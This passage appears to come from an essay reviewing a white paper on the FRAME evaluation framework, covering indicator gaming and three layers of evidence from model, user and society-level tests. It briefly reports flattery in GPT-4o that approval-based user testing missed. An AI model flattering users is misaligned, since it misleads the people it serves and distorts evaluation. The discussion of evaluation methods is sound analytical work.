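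The metrics hub's indicators could also become targets. Schwartz and Waters intend them for learning, not optimisation, but a vendor whose sales depend on a published indicator has a strong incentive to train its system to score well on it. Changing the tasks often and keeping some unpublished would reduce this problem. The white paper describes infrastructure still under development, so the case for FRAME rests on its design, and nobody yet knows whether its indicators predict how a system will perform in a real workplace.

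Schwartz and Waters sort evidence into three layers. Benchmarks give abstract knowledge of what a model can do, pilots and incident reports give knowledge of particular settings, and long studies across many sites show cumulative effects. The layers correspond roughly to evaluation at the level of the model, the user and society.

Tests at different levels catch different problems, so good results at one level can't replace tests at the others. Tests of the model led OpenAI to stop GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it. Tests with users could have caught the flattery in GPT-4o if they had measured something other than approval. A correlation between institutions' failures doesn't show up in any single workplace, so somebody has to compare many workplaces over time.

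Evidence about society also takes the longest to collect, and much of it arrives only after people have been harmed. Waiting for it is acceptable when the supplier can withdraw a faulty system in a day. If the loss would be irreversible, the assessor has to decide from model tests, small trials and limits on what the system can do, because the evidence about society would come only after the loss.
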